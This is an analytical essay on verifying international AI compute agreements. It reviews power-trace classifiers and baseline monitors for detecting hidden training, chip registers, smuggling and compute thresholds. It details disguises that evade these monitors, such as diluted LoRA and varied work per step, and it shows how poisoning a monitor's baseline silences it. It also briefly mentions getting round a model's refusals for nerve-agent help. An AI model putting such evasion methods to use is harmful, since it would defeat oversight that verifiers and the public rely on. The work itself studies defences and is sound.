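Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises that evaded the classifier and then retrained it on them, ending with 20 families of disguises. The original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, missed every run that used one particular disguise. To estimate how well a retrained classifier would detect an unforeseen disguise, they left each family out of the training data in turn. Average detection was 92.2 per cent, and it was at least 99.6 per cent for disguises that spread training over several GPUs, on machines with up to eight.

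The hardest disguise to detect was diluted low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the classifier caught only 42.6 per cent of the time. LoRA trains a small add-on to an existing model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and the attackers diluted this training by mixing it with a lot of ordinary inference. In this case, they had also been able to inspect an earlier version of the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the defender, because training on a given text takes three times as much computation as reading it, however the operator arranges the work. This is true, but it helps only a verifier who knows how much text the machine processed. Otherwise, an operator could pass off training as inference on three times as much text. The classifier also relies on telemetry, which an operator who controls the hardware could falsify.

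Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that dependence by using an external current probe. They made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training, because it briefly lowers the current and changes the mix of frequencies.

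They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The detection figures in the table are ranges across the 17 models, and the throughput figures cover the four models for which they report the slowdown.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the parameter update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
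| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Diluted low-rank adaptation was again the hardest to detect, because the update took up only about 1 per cent of each recording and hardly affected the averages that the classifier used. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. But they wrote the rule after they knew which disguise was hard to detect, so the range of 48 to 88 per cent is a better guide to how the classifier would do against a disguise they had not anticipated.

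### One meter for a whole building

A verifier would rather put one meter on the supply to a rack or a building than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether that would be enough. The researchers had no recordings from a real multi-GPU site, so they used simulated ones. For training, they used a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) in which the high-power phase fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. They had to build the model of inference themselves and could not check it against measurements.

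The rhythm of a real run wanders, since one overheated chip or congested cable slows every step. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called Viterbi tracking from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it computes how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, on a logarithmic scale relative to the frame's median. It then finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

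score = (total strength along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames.

A path that follows a slowly drifting rhythm incurs only a small penalty for moving. Fluctuations from inference peak at a different frequency in each frame, so the penalty cancels much of what a path gains by following them.

The team set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of recordings of other work would exceed it. The tracker then detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. When the rhythm drifted moderately, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected only 23 per cent. A fairly basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

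The simulated runs took between two-thirds of a second and two seconds per step. The Llama run described earlier took 6.2 seconds per step, so its basic rhythm is too slow for the tracker's search range. A verifier could extend that range by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs that slow.

Equipment between the chips and the meter can also remove the rhythm. To protect the grid, Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype of a filter and battery that sits between a rack and its supply and spreads a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more. Such devices may become common, because some new data centres have failed to get approval due to the power swings that training causes. The verifier would then have to put the meter on the rack's side of the device, or on the battery, which charges and discharges in time with the training.

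Kimpson and colleagues tried eight types of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the tracker detected at least 95 per cent of recordings at 43 of them. Adding random delays hid at most 24 per cent of recordings, and that setting made training take 159 per cent longer. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most recordings, with one form hiding 55 per cent and another 73 per cent. This disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each piece of text.

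To measure the effect on learning, the team trained a 30-million-parameter model on a single A100. The form that hid 55 per cent of recordings needed 267 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same prediction error. The form that hid 73 per cent needed 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent more after the team tuned the training settings for it.

### False alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day per meter, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A verifier with 1,000 meters would get nearly 2,900. If one of those meters was on a site that hid its training in 73 per cent of windows, it would produce about 78 genuine alarms a day, fewer than 3 per cent of the total. A verifier who counted alarms for each meter would still notice, because 78 is far above the normal three.

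Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful version of this count. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p).

The verifier multiplies together the factors from each window as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that looks as suspicious as only 1 per cent of innocent windows do multiplies the product by 5, and five such windows in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A completely unremarkable window halves the product. If the windows of an innocent site are independent, its chance of setting off the alarm is at most 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches. Simulations of 2,000 days of innocent work produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

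The team then simulated 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation.

| | Form needing 267% more computation | Form needing 93% more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The tracker missed 13 per cent of the runs that used the cheaper form of disguise, and more time would not have helped it catch most of them. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, because at certain step rates the disguised training looked almost exactly like innocent work in every window.

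A classifier on each chip would need similar care. At Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent false-positive rate, with a new decision every 30 seconds, each GPU would produce about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

Accumulating evidence does not help a verifier recognise innocent work that really does have a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of load that train no model, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests sent at regular intervals, and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. Each of the three classifiers they tried labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of every such load as training. A site with such a load would set off the alarm every day, and longer observation would make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer.

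Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by cataloguing the steady signals their own equipment produces. A verifier could do the same for each site, but would need access to the hardware to compile the catalogue. Even then, an alarm would show only that something at the site had a rhythm like training's.

### Flagging anything the operator did not declare

Alternatively, the operator can declare its permitted jobs, the verifier can record them, and the monitor can flag anything that looks different. The verifier then doesn't have to define what training looks like. In a later solo study, Kimpson tested this design with a current probe on one H200.

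The monitor used two sets of recordings, together called the baseline. The first set covered text generation, prompt reading and idling, and a program learned from it what the declared work normally looks like. The program had no examples of training. Kimpson used the second set, which covered text generation and idling, to choose a threshold that 5 per cent of declared five-second windows would exceed. An alarm required at least three of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

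Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The detection result is impressive, but the false-alarm result is weaker than it looks. The GPU was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. Seeing no false alarms while it generated text is compatible with a rate of 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day.

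The declared work also came from a single model with 168 million parameters. A commercial service may run dozens of much larger models and change them often, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work they do. The verifier may also need more than one recording session, because a short baseline that Kimpson took on a single day flagged 29 per cent of text-generation windows from other days.

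### When the baseline is wrong

The errors caused by a faulty baseline may or may not be obvious to the verifier. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. This made the monitor useless, but a verifier could at least see that something was wrong.

Leaving idling out of the first set but keeping it in the second, which an inspector could do by honest mistake, had a much worse effect. The program then scored idling as highly unusual, which raised the alarm threshold. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on text generation or idling.

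Training a model during the recording, the tampering mentioned earlier, also keeps the monitor from raising alarms, and very little training is enough. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. Detection of one hidden run, in which training and inference shared the chip, fell to zero, and the monitor still raised no alarms on declared work.

The verifier can test for silent failure with a positive control, a job known to be training, which the monitor should flag. This would expose the inspector's mistake, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training windows. It would not expose the 90 seconds of tampering, because the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training afterwards and missed only the hidden run. To catch such tampering, the control has to resemble the disguise that the operator might use.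 A verifier who chose this design to avoid collecting examples of disguised training would still need some to test the monitor.

### Choosing between the two designs

An alarm from a classifier indicates that the work looks like training, while an alarm from a baseline monitor only shows that the work differs from what the operator declared. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time, and the classifier he built for comparison raised no alarm. The classifier's result is correct if an agreement bans only training, and the monitor's is correct if the operator must declare every job.

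Hidden training is harder to disguise from the baseline monitor than from a classifier, because to fool the monitor it has to look like one of the declared jobs, not just unlike the classifier's examples of training.

A classifier can also behave unpredictably on work missing from its examples. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from the published recordings of Gargiulo and Kulp and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier that had learned from disguised training caught the run in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of innocent prompt reading as training. The one that had learned only from undisguised work made that error in 2.4 per cent of windows but missed the shared-chip run completely. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, so this is not a fair comparison of the two designs. But the results suggest that a verifier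 cannot assume a classifier will be as accurate at a new site as it was in the laboratory.

Kimpson's own classifier, given examples from the same GPU, also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half-hour of text generation. Both designs can use the same probe, so a verifier could run them together. The monitor would detect departures from the declaration, and the classifier would help the inspectors decide which to investigate first.

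### What it costs to hide

Critics can fairly object that operators will find ways around these methods. Three of the four studies found a disguise that often worked, and the fourth found that tampering with the baseline often worked. Defenders reply that hiding training is expensive and has to succeed for the whole run.

Disguising the seventeen-day training run imagined at the start would stretch it to between three and a half and eight weeks, at the throughput losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. A company would gain less from such a run and could be caught at any point during the extra weeks. A state with chips to spare might accept the delay. The measurements also cover only the disguises that a few researchers thought of, and a better disguise might slow training less. Nobody knows whether a model thousands of times larger would also need the 93 per cent extra computation measured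 on a 30-million-parameter model.

Most of the simulated disguised runs were exposed because they had to stay hidden for the whole run. In the other 25, the evidence never built up, so they went undetected.

Adding a different kind of sensor may help more than monitoring for longer. Rahman and Tajdari measured one computer's power at the wall socket as well as on the GPU. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's. For four of the disguises it was 180 to 230 watts higher, because they kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's counters did not register that processor's work, so an operator using one of these disguises would need a separate way to hide it from the wall meter.

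Low-rank adaptation, the hardest case for both classifiers, modifies an existing model and cannot build a frontier model from scratch. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that nobody trained a large new model on these chips than for the stricter claim that the chips did only inference. But the stricter claim may be the one that matters, since a small modification can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

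None of the four studies tested an operator with the time and money to keep refining a disguise against a fixed detector. Rahman and Tajdari came closest with their five rounds, but they did not try attacks that rewrite the low-level programs on the GPU. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the monitor.

None of the studies recorded a real site with many machines, either. The largest real test used eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-GPU training with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. Ko and Zhu could not check their simulated power profiles quantitatively because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. The companies that hold those measurements include those a verifier would want to monitor.

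## Violations that happen outside the monitored hardware

In every test of premise 3 so far, the hidden work ran on a chip that somebody was measuring. An operator with a second building can avoid disguising its work by running honest inference at the declared site, where the meters give the expected readings, and training a model in a building that inspectors don't know about. Premise 3 therefore assumes that the monitored hardware is all the hardware that matters, which no meter can test.

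### Counting chip-hours

The usual answer is compute accounting. The verifier lists every accelerator an operator has, checks what each one did, and adds up the unexplained hours. If those hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the run did not happen on those chips.

The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the verifier has confirmed how 95 per cent of the hours were used, 360,000 remain unverified each month, and a hidden run using only those would take more than nineteen months. But twenty such sites would together have enough unverified hours to complete the run in a single month, so the verifier has to add up unverified hours across sites.

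An operator could also overstate how much time a declared job needs. It might declare 100 hours for a job that efficient code would finish in 80, and use the other 20 for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests looking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. The verifier would need to know how fast the job could have run, which the paper lists as an open problem.

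*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might account for the use of AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 6 × 10^23 operations.) At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the model weights in its memory and store a hash of them where the operator could not alter it. The operator would keep a full record of each training run, and the verifier would check that the recorded run produced those weights.

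An operator that has the chips in its possession could probably defeat the logging software. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. To catch a run with probability p, they need to examine

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips, where q is the share of the operator's chips that hold evidence of the run.

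Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and completes a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations in thirty days. At the chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the run occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips used will have saved at least one during the run, so the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot is about 3.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors must examine 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year. Running more slowly on fewer chips hardly helps the operator, because inspectors then have more months to find a snapshot.

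Strictly speaking, Shavit's guarantee covers only training runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit would not prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped training at that point.

Several operators could each lend a few chips to a shared training run, either on their own or under government orders. The verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

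### What the register needs

The inspectors' sample is reliable only if the register they draw it from lists every chip and its owner. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to find and partly because few companies make the chips.

In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips precisely enough for efficient AI training. Inspectors could count each factory's output, then track each chip through cutting and packaging to its first owner. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would have to account for them. Owners would report resales and breakages, and random inspections would check whether the register of owners was still accurate.

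A register of AI chips would be incomplete from the start, because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them by 2023. Many of these chips lacked the security features Shavit's scheme needs, and governments might never locate some of them. They therefore limit how small a training run the scheme can reliably detect. Shavit also exempts some chips from logging, because the same accelerators are used for work such as climate modelling and there was no straightforward way to distinguish training from other jobs.

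### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls, which have tried since 2022 to keep advanced accelerators out of China, give some idea of how many chips a register might miss. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

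An operator needs about 1,600 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, to complete 10^25 operations in six months. That is a quarter of 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips. The chips would draw about 1.1 megawatts before cooling, less than many factories use. Even if a register missed only one smuggled chip in a hundred, the missed chips would be enough for several such runs, if one party could gather them.

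A future verifier might still learn about chips smuggled into China. The buyers broke American law, not an agreement to declare their chips, and a Chinese government that joined such an agreement might declare them all. But the verifier could not confirm that declaration from the manufacturers' sales records, because those records list other destinations for the chips.

Trade statistics show a similar discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but does not prove smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese procurement records to find universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, bundled into larger contracts.

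Physical inspection may not have done better. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), two of the men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI says the defendants set out bogus equipment to pass audits. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* describes dummy servers with Super Micro's boxes and labels, meant for inspectors to count while the real servers were on their way to China. These are allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

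If the allegations are true, the inspectors made the mistake of counting boxes rather than checking the chips inside. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would read the serial number from the chip itself, and a dummy server could not supply one. They would also choose which chips to inspect, so the operator would not know in advance which ones it had to produce.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues assume that any single verification method will have gaps. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work ran as declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known sites did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared sites exist. They then describe six "layers", each of which is meant to cover all four tasks by itself if fully built.

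| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that record their own work and resist tampering | Verifiers may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices that read data passing between chips | Full coverage would require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters outside the chips, plus trusted computers to check the declared work | Margins of error that could hide smaller jobs |
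| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who know of a violation and report it | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees who struggle to keep up a shared lie | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The four tasks all matter because an operator will cheat wherever detection is least likely. Suppose a scheme catches 95 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of hidden jobs at known sites, but only 20 per cent of hidden sites. The operator will build a hidden site and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught, however well the scheme detects other violations.

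Adding layers helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of six layers independently misses half of all hidden sites, a site has less than a 2 per cent chance of escaping all six, but that chance could be close to 50 per cent if every layer depends on the same incomplete chip register. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is true of a power meter and a whistleblower but less true of the technical layers when the task is to find undeclared sites.

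The layers built around network taps and analogue sensors rely on other tools to deal with violations outside the monitored hardware. One relies on tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, with inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The other relies on sealed servers that block forbidden work. The on-chip layer puts a similar lock inside the chip, which might stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. A lock would work against a second, unmonitored building, because the chips there would soon be useless. But it requires tamper-proofing that nobody has yet shown to work on AI chips, and whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's computers. The verifier would also first need to monitor the factories to make sure every new chip had a lock.

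The other three layers depend on people, as does much of the tracking, since someone has to inspect the chips and review the camera footage. Under Premise 2, the verifier would have a reading that did not rely on anyone's reports, but this is not possible for undeclared sites.

An employee's testimony differs, though, from what a company chooses to tell an auditor, because the employee can report a hidden cluster against the company's wishes. The cluster stays secret only if everyone involved stays silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

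A whistleblower programme could confidentially show employees some of what their employer had declared, so that they could spot omissions. It could also arrange regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. A state might respond by giving the undeclared work to a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely. That becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people need to know about it.

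Satellite images, including infrared ones, may reveal a large data centre, and suppliers of specialised equipment may know where they delivered it. Baker and colleagues treat these sources only as supplements, because an operator could build underground or spread the work over many small sites.

### One training run, many small sites

An operator that spreads its training over small sites can keep each one below the size that attracts inspectors. Ten sites with 1,000 accelerators each could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days, at the usual rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per accelerator. One site would take nine and a half months.

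The sites would have to exchange model updates over long-distance links. If the amount of data can be reduced as much as Scher and Thiergart assume, an ordinary gigabit business line could carry these updates. The interconnect cap described earlier would not limit this traffic, because it exists only where a verifier has installed it.

The cap could fail even at monitored sites if methods for training over slow links improved enough. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training adapted to slow links still needs about 150 times the data rate of text inference. If researchers cut training traffic by a further factor of 150, no cap could block training while allowing normal inference. The proposed cap would stop working somewhat before that point.

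These savings are assumptions, and a model trained this way might learn less from each operation. Scher and Thiergart expect that a developer with no agreement to evade would still prefer a few large data centres. But an operator trying to hide would accept some waste, so they conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small sites, including ones with about 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls it rather than by location, so ten small sites under one owner count as one large cluster. Searching for big buildings would not help against an operator who uses small sites, but tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers still would.

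### The same capability from fewer operations

Even a complete register with a fixed threshold would protect less each year, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with fewer operations. A limit of 10^26 operations therefore gradually comes to permit models that it once ruled out. The rate of improvement is uncertain and matters a great deal. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a run that takes 10^26 today if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year.

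| Time from now | Operations at threefold a year | Chips for a six-month run | Operations at sixfold a year | Chips for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 15,900 | 10^26 | 15,900 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,600 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,800 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 |

The run would take about 25 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations at the slower rate, and 15 months at the faster rate. A cluster of 440 chips is also well below the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues set as the lower limit of their scheme.

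Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the number of inspections would then rise quickly. In Shavit's method, the number of chips to inspect grows roughly in proportion to the world's total computing power and inversely with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that pace and efficiency improved threefold a year, the verifier would need 7.5 times as many inspections each year as the year before. Shavit's 232 inspectors would become about 13,000 in two years.

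Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can hold back a capability indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. If governments needed longer, they could restrict chip production or costly experiments to find better algorithms, though both restrictions would be expensive.

Detection also has to come early. Shavit points out that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run them on consumer graphics cards, which no register would cover.

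### How soon verification could work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) tries to judge what would remain feasible if most of these trends went badly. It assumes that training across many sites would lose little efficiency and that algorithms might improve rapidly. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

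On those assumptions, they concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. States would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, and a shared data centre that each side had checked for itself, where they could test confidential information without revealing it.

This is an expert judgement, and nobody has yet tried to evade such a system at scale. Its agreement with Baker and colleagues is also weaker support than it might seem, because Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-wrote their report too. The serious effort had not begun when the two reports appeared. Baker and colleagues found that funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each, and had announced a further $2–10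 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about verifying AI in mobile devices used for sensitive purposes, especially weapons. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work. Some of the obstacles are technical, but governments are also very reluctant to let a rival examine how their weapons work. If an agreement exempted military data centres for similar reasons, a government could train a forbidden model there, and even a complete register of civilian chips would not reveal it.

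## Why physical quantities do not identify harmful outputs

Suppose a verifier has found every accelerator in a country and trusted meters cover them all. The readings show no hidden training, and the chips have run only models that the parties to an agreement approved. Someone may still have used one of those models to plan an attack. Premise 4 is that the activity a meter confines is the behaviour that matters. This premise fails for claims about content, and a more accurate meter would not change that.

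### Two requests to one model

Two people could each send 60 tokens to an approved model with 100 billion parameters and get 500 back. One might run safety at a chemical depot and ask how to destroy a stock of nerve agent. The other might have found a way around the model's refusals and ask how to make nerve agent.

Each exchange takes about 1.1 × 10^14 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. One accelerator running at the usual rate does this in 0.28 seconds and uses roughly 200 joules. Each answer is about 2 kilobytes of text. A verifier who knew all these figures exactly still could not tell which person was which.

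The objection behind this example has three steps:

1. Whether an output is harmful depends on what it means, who receives it and what they do with it.
2. Outputs with very different meanings can take practically the same energy, time and traffic.
3. So readings of energy, time and traffic cannot separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

Anthropic's safeguards for its own models support the first step. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, themselves language models, that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. Vetted customers can get exemptions, so Anthropic may allow one laboratory an answer that it blocks for a stranger. The classifiers are not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Experts told Anthropic that a model would contribute to such weapons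 mostly by helping with long processes over repeated conversations. Even someone who reads a whole conversation may therefore not know enough to judge whether it is harmful.

The two energy readings would not be identical, because a chip's power draw depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, and different texts produce different numbers. But the readings for two harmless answers would also differ, and there is no known reason for a dangerous answer to use consistently more or less energy than a harmless one.

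A verifier needs only one bit of information, whether the output is harmful, and doesn't have to reconstruct the text. A power trace can often show whether a chip is training, because training is a different procedure from inference. But a harmful and a harmless answer about a nerve agent come from the same procedure, with the same layers running in the same order. Some accidental clues may exist. For example, refusals tend to be short, but an operator could remove that clue by padding the output.

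Lennart Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing hardware, has concluded that no mechanism separates good AI from bad AI in general. He does not oppose hardware-based regulation, however. In a 2023 interview, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, he was encouraged that probably fewer than 30 actors in the world were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. With a list that short, a regulator knows whom to question, but not which of them is doing anything dangerous.

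*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, considers how a state might secretly break an agreement and ranks running an approved model for a forbidden use as the hardest violation to catch. His examples of forbidden uses include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with dangerous dual-use science. Whether that help is forbidden depends on who the user is as well as what the model writes. Cankaya also expects that aggregate figures, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, would be of little use in checking compliance with such rules.

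### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Legislators faced a milder form of this problem when they wanted to regulate dangerous models before anyone knew which models were dangerous. Many chose compute thresholds, which require measures such as testing and incident reporting for any model trained with more than a set number of operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

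Researchers disagreed in 2024 about how much the imprecision matters. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* agreed that the thresholds were imperfect and insufficient by themselves, but defended them as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because training compute is easy to count and correlates with what a model can do. They saw tests of a model's capabilities as a supplement to the threshold.

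A compute threshold is a useful filter only while most models fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Legislators can raise the threshold to cover fewer models, though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

A deeper difficulty is that developers can now improve a model's results without training it further, by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that no single benchmark score can fully describe a leading model, because the score depends on how much computation the model gets during the test and how the tester allocates it. A model below a training threshold might therefore match one above it. *Beyond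 Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that uses inference heavily. It also reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that training compute triggers all of them and that none attaches a duty to inference.

This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from extra inference level off unless researchers do substantial work to extend them, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. The paper still considers the trend a big challenge to thresholds. Adding inference to the count would not solve the problem neatly, because the total would then depend on how the model was used as well as on the model itself.

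A power meter registers inference as readily as training, but harmful inference can use too little computation for a limit on a site's total to prevent it. Suppose someone has the 100-billion-parameter model attempt a dangerous task a thousand times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. That takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or about 83 minutes on one accelerator. A training run of 10^24 operations uses 500,000 times as much computation. Any limit loose enough to permit an ordinary commercial service would also permit this task.

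For claims about amount, premise 4 was at best approximately true, and inference has made it less accurate. The case for using training size as a first filter still holds, and *Beyond Training* accepts it. A very large training run remains a good reason to look closely at a model, but a small one is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

### Traces that can be read as text

The second step of the objection is plausible for energy, time and traffic volume, but some physical traces carry much more information. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, and *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies a trace that this design produces.

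In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation. In gpt-oss-20b, the model that Nuriyev and Kulp used, the router picks 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 from 32, so one choice can carry up to

log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits,

and the 24 choices for one token up to 363 bits. In practice some choices are much commoner than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp put the ceiling at 206 bits. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18.

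The routing choices could therefore carry enough information to reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model, recorded which experts handled each token, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from those choices. It recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly in passages it had not seen. A simpler network that considered each token separately recovered 63.1 per cent, so much of the improvement came from using the choices for surrounding tokens as context.

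A verifier with a routing trace could probably tell the two nerve agent requests apart. Step 2 therefore does not hold for every physical trace, although it holds for the coarse readings that most proposals rely on.

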